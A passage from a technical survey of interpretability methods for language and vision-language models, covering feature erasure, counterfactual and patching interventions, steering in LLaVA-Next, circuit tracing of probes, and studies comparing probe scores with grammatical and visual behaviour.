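Elazar and colleagues also erased features at each of BERT's layers and let the later layers run on the edited activations. This measures how erasing a feature at each layer affects word prediction. For part of speech, the effect did not follow probe accuracy. When the word was visible, probes were above 80% accurate at every layer, but erasure did the most damage at layer 11, where word-prediction accuracy fell 41 points more than when random directions were erased. When the word was hidden, erasure mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

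BERT's later layers can rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points if the erasure was at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 if it was at a later one. In the first case, layer 11 may matter most because only one layer remains to repair the damage, so the result doesn't show that BERT uses part of speech only at that layer.

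With the word hidden, recovery followed nearly the opposite pattern. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33–42% accuracy, little better than the 32% from guessing. The difference probably arises because BERT can recompute the part of speech from a visible word such as "walked", but has to rely on context when the word is hidden. The effect of erasing a feature at one layer therefore depends on both how much the network uses the feature and how easily it can recover it.

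### Changing a feature instead of deleting it

An activation without any tense is an odd thing to give a network, since every verb it normally processes has one. Researchers can instead make a counterfactual activation, which has the opposite value of the feature and otherwise stays as it was. One way is to adjust the activation in small steps that raise the probe's probability for the desired label:

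h′ = h + η ∇ log p(desired label | h)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the log probability rises fastest. For a linear probe with two labels, this direction is always parallel to w, so changing the feature means moving the activation along the probe's own direction. Moving it to the mirror image of its starting point on the other side of the probe's boundary gives

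h′ = h − 2 × ((w·h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

With weights (−1, 1) and b = 0, this turns "walked" at (1, 2) into (2, 1), the activation of "walks". Real activations are less tidy, but the example shows why changing a feature can produce a more natural activation than deleting it.

In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used gradients from a probe for whether the subject is singular or plural to correct a language model's activations. According to Belinkov, this hardly affected the model's general performance but improved it on sentences designed to test agreement between subject and verb. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues concluded that probes do not always do so, and both conclusions can be right. The 2018 result also shows that a feature that matters for only a few words can look unimportant when researchers measure accuracy over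 all words.

Activation patching takes the new value from a real input. If the rows of a probe's weight matrix span a subspace and P projects onto it, researchers run the network on one input to get h₁ and on another to get h₂, then continue the second run with

h₂′ = h₂ − Ph₂ + Ph₁

If patching shifts the output for the second input towards the first input's value of the feature, the network uses information in the patched subspace. Barez and colleagues contrast erasure, which tests whether a network depends on the information, with patching, which tests whether the information in the probe's subspace is enough to produce the behaviour.

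### Where steering works in LLaVA-Next

The layers where probes succeed can differ widely from those where interventions work. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two in LLaVA-Next 7B, a vision-language model that combines a CLIP image encoder with the language model Vicuna. They averaged the activations over all image positions and trained linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The probes did well throughout the language model, with results similar to those of probes on the features of dedicated image models.

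Researchers used steering to change what the model "sees". They chose 50 random pairs of categories, and for each pair they subtracted the average activation of the original category from that of the target and added the difference at every image position. A second AI model rated the answers for coherence and for how well they matched the target, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. Steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic, so the description kept the outdoor setting.

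Steering worked best in the early to middle layers and less well in later ones, even though a linear probe could still decode the category there. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the activations at all image positions to zero, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 of 32 it barely affected their coherence. They conclude that by then the model has moved the image information it needs to the text positions. The model no longer uses the image positions, but they still hold the category, probably because nothing removes it from the residual stream.

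A peak rule could therefore place object category in this model at a layer where erasing it from the image positions would change nothing. However, the experiment with zeros measured coherence, and a description can read well without matching the picture. The decline in steering is better evidence because those ratings depended on content. The steering directions were differences between averages, not the probes' weights, so the study compares layers fairly but doesn't test the directions the probes found.

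Rajaram and colleagues computed directions from text in two ways, using the model's activations for the category names and using its output vocabulary. Neither kind steered the image better than random vectors did. This fits the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that image features take the form of language features only in later layers.

### Tracing a probe back through the network

Interventions test a probe's direction, but they don't explain how the network produces activations along it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* addresses this with circuit tracing, which follows a number inside the network back to the parts that contributed to it. Researchers usually trace the score of the next token, but this study traced the scores of probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B.

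To do the tracing, the study replaced the network's MLPs with a transcoder, a model that rebuilds their output as a sum of a few learned patterns. With the remaining non-linear steps held fixed, every contribution is linear, so the study could calculate how much each pattern added to the probe's score. The result is a graph of the patterns and their connections.

The study also proposes a new dating rule based on the "belief point", the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most in a single step, among layers with near-peak accuracy. This rule uses the same reasoning as the largest-gain rule but measures the gain in probe score instead of accuracy. The belief points were layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity.

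The term "belief point" is too strong for toxicity. Probes could decode toxicity from the early layers, and much of the probe's score at later layers came from two patterns in the first layer, one for insults about mental capacity and the other for expletives and slurs. For all four concepts, the graphs for neighbouring layers overlapped by about 90% from roughly layers 8 to 12 onward. A large jump at layer 22 could mean that the network strengthens a feature already present in much earlier layers. Activations also tend to grow with depth, which can make late rises in a raw score look larger. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the rule placed the belief point for truthfulness at layer 1, where the probe was only 55% accurate.

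Tracing was more convincing as a check on what the probes detect. The most informative pattern for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active for praise and criticism, so it seems to detect film reviews rather than their sentiment. One of the main patterns for truthfulness responded to place names, which are common in the false statements used to train the probe.

The study then removed patterns and measured the probe score and the next token. It grouped the patterns by whether they appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the next token's graph, or in both.

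| Patterns removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe's graph only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next token's graph only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The study concludes that separate mechanisms represent a concept and produce the output. In one of its examples, a report quotes a toxic remark and continues with the harmless word "removed". The model has to recognise the toxicity, but the next word need not be toxic.

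Part of this separation comes from how the study chose the groups. Patterns that appear only in the probe's graph were already unimportant for the next token according to the tracing, so removing them should change that token little. The experiment confirms that the tracing was accurate, but it doesn't show that the model ignores toxicity when it writes. The patterns in both graphs affected both measures, and for truthfulness they accounted for most of the probe score. A concept could also influence words later in the answer, which a test of one token would miss.

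### Objections and replies

Erasure may remove more than its target. If nouns tend to come late in a sentence, a probe for part of speech will partly rely on position, and projecting out its direction also deletes some information about position. Comparisons with random directions don't solve this, because a random direction is unlikely to contain as much of any useful feature. A better test is to give the erased labels back to the model, as Elazar and colleagues did. Another remedy is SPLINCE, a relative of LEACE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as also requiring the edit to preserve the covariance between the activations and the label of the main task. This protects a known feature, but the researcher has to specify which one.

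Erasure may also remove too little. Suppose a layer encodes tense in one direction for questions and in the opposite direction for statements. The averages for past and present could be equal over all sentences, so LEACE would change nothing, although a probe trained only on questions would succeed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group defined by the task. Non-linearly encoded information can survive both kinds of erasure, and later layers can make it linear. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found higher probe accuracy in the layers after an erasure. Their remark that a network can't use a feature when a probe does no better than chance is therefore too strong, at least for linear probes.

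Edited activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, so a drop in performance might only show that the network handles strange inputs badly. Sanghavi's depth study and amnesic probing both compare the drop with the one from editing random directions. However, using the same number of directions doesn't make the changes the same size, because activations may vary far more along the probe's directions than along random ones. LEACE keeps the edited activations closer to normal by changing them as little as it can. Patching also helps because each of the two parts it combines comes from a real input, though the combination may still be new to the network.

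An erasure that has no effect is the hardest result to interpret. A network may hold the same information in several places, so Barez and colleagues warn that it may have been using the deleted copy even if its performance doesn't change. INLP removes copies that a linear probe can find in the same activation, but not copies at other positions. In LLaVA-Next, for example, deleting the image positions after layer 12 does little harm even though the model's answer depends on the image, because the text positions already hold the necessary information.

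Ravichander and colleagues seem to take the opposite view, that a model which keeps its accuracy after losing a feature does not need it. The disagreement is mostly about the difference between using a feature and needing it. A network may normally use a feature but manage without it, just as a person who takes the same route to work every day can take another when that one is closed. If erasing a feature at one place has no effect, this shows at most that the network can do without it there. To find out whether the network normally uses the feature there, researchers have to change its value and see whether the output changes to match. Even this test can fail if an unchanged copy elsewhere affects the output more than the edited one, so a thorough test changes every copy researchers can find.

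## Comparisons between probe results and model behaviour

Researchers can also check whether a model behaves as if it had the feature, without changing its activations. They measure how well a probe reads the feature, test the model on a task that should require it, and compare the scores. If models use the feature, those with higher probe scores should do better on the task. Within one model, the probe and the model should tend to succeed on the same examples. Researchers can also compare scores across training checkpoints. In RoBERTa, linguistic probe scores levelled off before the model's preference for grammatical sentences did.

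### Syntax probes and grammar tests in 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe scores with behaviour in 32 open-weight language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. The first, the structural probe, recovers a tree from the distances between activations. The second is a variant that can only rotate the activations and rescale the result. The third predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of each link right. A probe's score is the share of links it identifies correctly.

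The researchers measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. For example, one pair is "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

For each model, Agarwal and colleagues picked the layer with the best treebank score and ran its probe on BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They then fitted a regression across the 32 models:

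BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × syntax probe score + β₂ × control score + error

The control guards against the possibility that some models simply have better activations, which could raise both scores without syntax playing any part. It comes from a probe that predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The results without the control were:

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
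|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotation and scaling only | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word each word depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe finds 10 percentage points more of the links scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes was significant, and the structural probe explained about 5% of the variation between models.

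BLiMP also divides its sets into 13 grammatical phenomena. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, where a word such as "herself" must match the noun it refers to. No syntax probe significantly predicted accuracy on any other phenomenon, not even subject-verb agreement. The control probe, which was designed to ignore syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that the result for anaphors is spurious.

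They also compared individual sentences. For four difficult sets, they checked whether the structural probe found the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of pairs. If their results were unrelated and either was right half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs. In another test, only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right than on those they got wrong.

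### Replies in defence of probing

These results are a good reason not to substitute syntax probes for grammar tests when comparing models, but they do not rule out a moderate relation between the two. The structural probe's R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not 32 independent cases.

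Without the correction for testing 13 phenomena, the structural probe's results for four more phenomena would have been significant. In two of these four, however, models with better probe scores did worse on the grammar test, which supports the view that there is no consistent relation.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the third probe's failure to predict model performance to the models' BLiMP accuracies being too similar. That does not explain the results for the difficult sets, where both the models' accuracy and the probes' success varied widely.

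Another reply is that the probes and the tests measure different features. A syntax tree shows which noun is the subject, but to predict the right verb form, a model must also encode whether that noun is singular or plural. Timing is also a problem in decoder models, which made up 21 of the 32. The probability of "aggravate" depends on the activations up to "vase", whereas the probe reads the activation at "aggravate", which the model computes only after receiving that word. The probe could therefore find a link between the subject and the verb that was not yet available when the model predicted the verb. Syntax probes also tend to link neighbouring words, so their scores partly reflect how the words are arranged.

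Two later studies avoid some of this mismatch by probing for grammaticality itself. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as the probe's weights. They counted a probe as successful on a BLiMP set if its accuracy exceeded that of probes fitted to shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters and found that a wide range of them clearly separated the two kinds of sentence. Other properties of the sentences could not fully explain this separation.

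Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On English grammar benchmarks, including BLiMP, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. The probabilities were better at separating plausible from implausible sentences when all the sentences were grammatical. A model may therefore fail a grammar test because its probabilities also reflect a sentence's plausibility, although BLiMP's closely matched pairs limit this problem. On similar pairs in Dutch, the probabilities were more accurate than the probes at identifying the grammatical sentence in all four models tested.

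The choice of layer is also questionable, because the layer where trees are easiest to read may not be the one that influences the output, as the steering experiments on LLaVA-Next showed for object categories. Testing every layer could reveal a stronger relation between probe results and behaviour. But with many layers, one may correlate with behaviour by chance, so researchers would have to confirm the relation on other models.

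### Three measurements of the same decision

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested the probe and the model on the same decision. Its 48 sentences, in English, Chinese and German, resemble "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". The person leaving is Mary in the first sentence (object control) and John in the second (subject control), so a model that always picks the nearest noun gets only the first type right.

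The study measures accuracy at three levels. Behavioural deployment is how often the model ranks the right person above the other when asked. For the LM-head readout, the researchers apply the model's output matrix to each layer's activations and compare the scores of the two names. This requires no training. Probe recoverability is the accuracy of the best of the trained linear probes. Guessing gives 50% at every level.

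| Model | Behaviour | LM head, best layer | Probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 46.9% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

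The gap was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B. On direct questions about subject control, it answered 25.0% correctly, compared with 66.7% accuracy for the LM head and 90.3% for the probe. Lu and colleagues conclude that models encode who does what but fall back on the nearest noun when they answer.

The order in the table is partly a result of the method, because the LM-head and probe scores are each the best of many layers, while behaviour gives only one score. With only 48 sentences, the best of a few dozen layers could easily reach 60% by chance.

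The probes may also have learned which verb goes with which answer. When Lu and colleagues tested them on verbs absent from their training data, accuracy on subject control in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B fell from 90% to 47%. This test is harsh because all the German subject-control sentences use the same verb, so excluding that verb removes all of them from the training data. But accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter model's probe fell only from 99% to 97%.

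That model is therefore the best evidence for encoded but unused syntax, but its gap mostly disappeared when the researchers asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Its behavioural accuracy was then 92–94%, so much of the original gap probably came from a preference for one position in the list. The nearest-noun explanation does not fit every model either. On direct questions, the original Qwen3-0.6B got 71% right for subject control but only 38% for object control, where the nearest noun is the correct answer.

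Lu and colleagues copied activations from one sentence into another at different layers to locate the gap. In the two models without instruction tuning, this corrected most answers about subject control at or near the layer where the probe did best. In two instruction-tuned Qwen models, copying worked best ten layers after the probe's peak, at layer 26 instead of 16 in the small model and 27 instead of 17 in the large one. Adding the probe's direction to the small model's activations changed no answers.

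The delay depends on which probe it is measured from. The small model's best probe for subject control peaked at layer 19, which reduces the delay to seven layers. In the large model, a probe on a different combination of words peaked at layer 22, only five layers before the best layer for copying.

### Visual evidence that models do not use

When a VLM gives the wrong colour for a car, the right colour may never have reached the language model, or the model may have encoded it and failed to use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

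Their method, VELens, multiplies the activation at each image position by the language model's output matrix to score every word in the vocabulary as a possible next word. If the car is yellow, VELens calculates the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". It averages this share over the part of the image that contains the car, which gives one number per layer. A small logistic regression then uses these numbers to classify the evidence as present or absent.

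An ordinary linear probe learns a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, and needs labelled examples of each colour it detects. VELens takes its directions from the model's output matrix and learns only how much weight to give each layer, so it can test for a colour that was not in its training data. It did at least as well as trained linear probes for the attributes tested.

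However, VELens looks for image features in the form the model uses for output words. Venhoff and colleagues found that image features take the form of language features only in later layers, so VELens may detect them at later layers than an ordinary probe would. In Qwen, VELens detected strong evidence for material in early layers, while evidence for colour rose sharply near the final layer. Veikherman and colleagues found no single layer where visual evidence becomes accessible across models and attributes.

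Evidence for both the object and the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object in the image:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors without detected evidence) / (the same share after adding noise)

For example, if the method finds no evidence in 15% of errors, and that share rises to 60% after noise is added, at least 75% of the errors involve unused evidence. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

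The bound assumes that the method fails to find evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does in the noisy images. This may not hold for objects with a typical colour. A model that recognises a banana could represent "yellow" without encoding the colour in the picture. In the noisy images, the noise would hide the banana as well. The method also does not directly compare the right answer with the model's answer, so an error can count as unused evidence even if the evidence for the wrong answer was stronger.

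An intervention gives the diagnosis some independent support. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text tokens to the object's part of the image, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the method had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the method separates two kinds of error, but the 12% suggests that it also misses some usable evidence.

### Reading positions from charts

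Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, probed the two halves of a VLM separately. They asked three models, LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, simple questions about scatter plots, such as what the coordinates of the red star were. Average accuracy was between 55% and 69%. All three always counted a single point correctly but never 16 points.

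Linear probes read the points' coordinates from the image encoders with 100% accuracy, even for combinations of coordinates absent from the training data. Accuracy was lower in the language models. It dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, rose slowly in LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the transfer from the image encoder to the language model.

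The two sets of probes are hard to compare, though. The encoder probes take as input all the image patches joined end to end, about 2 million numbers in LLaMA-3.2. Each patch has a fixed place in this list, so a probe can easily recover a point's location and might do nearly as well on an untrained encoder. The language-model probes use only the text tokens, but in LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 the language model's activations at the image positions could still have contained the coordinates.

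A behavioural experiment gives stronger evidence that reading coordinates is a bottleneck. Giving the models the correct coordinates as text greatly improved the answers of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision on most of the basic tasks, so these two models could often use coordinates once they had them. But it made all three models worse at judging correlations, clusters and other patterns across many points, so reading coordinates is not their only difficulty.

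### What behaviour and interventions can each settle

Comparing probe scores with model behaviour can test whether the scores predict how well models perform on ordinary inputs. An intervention cannot test this, because it measures the effect of an artificial change. In amnesic probing, for instance, erasing part-of-speech information made BERT's predictions worse, but that result does not show how many of BERT's usual mistakes come from encoding part of speech badly.

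Comparison with a model that lacks the behaviour can also show how much of a probe's score comes from the input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict which prompts would lead a 70-billion-parameter model to produce an unusual type of response. The probes reached a balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, of 87% on this model and 72% on a small model that never produced such responses. The small model's score was still high because the prompts that triggered the responses were more ambiguous than the others. Only the remaining 15 percentage points could reflect something specific to the large model, and some of that difference may come from its more detailed representation of the prompt.

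Comparing probe results with behaviour across models cannot show that a model uses the feature the probe finds. Larger models might have both clearer syntax trees and better grammar without using the trees to choose words. Conversely, all the models could rely on their trees without any correlation appearing, if the trees were equally good in every model and differences in vocabulary caused the errors. Researchers can distinguish these cases with an intervention, in which they change the tree in one model and measure whether its choice of words changes. They can also intervene on individual layers, whereas a model's final answer reflects all of them.
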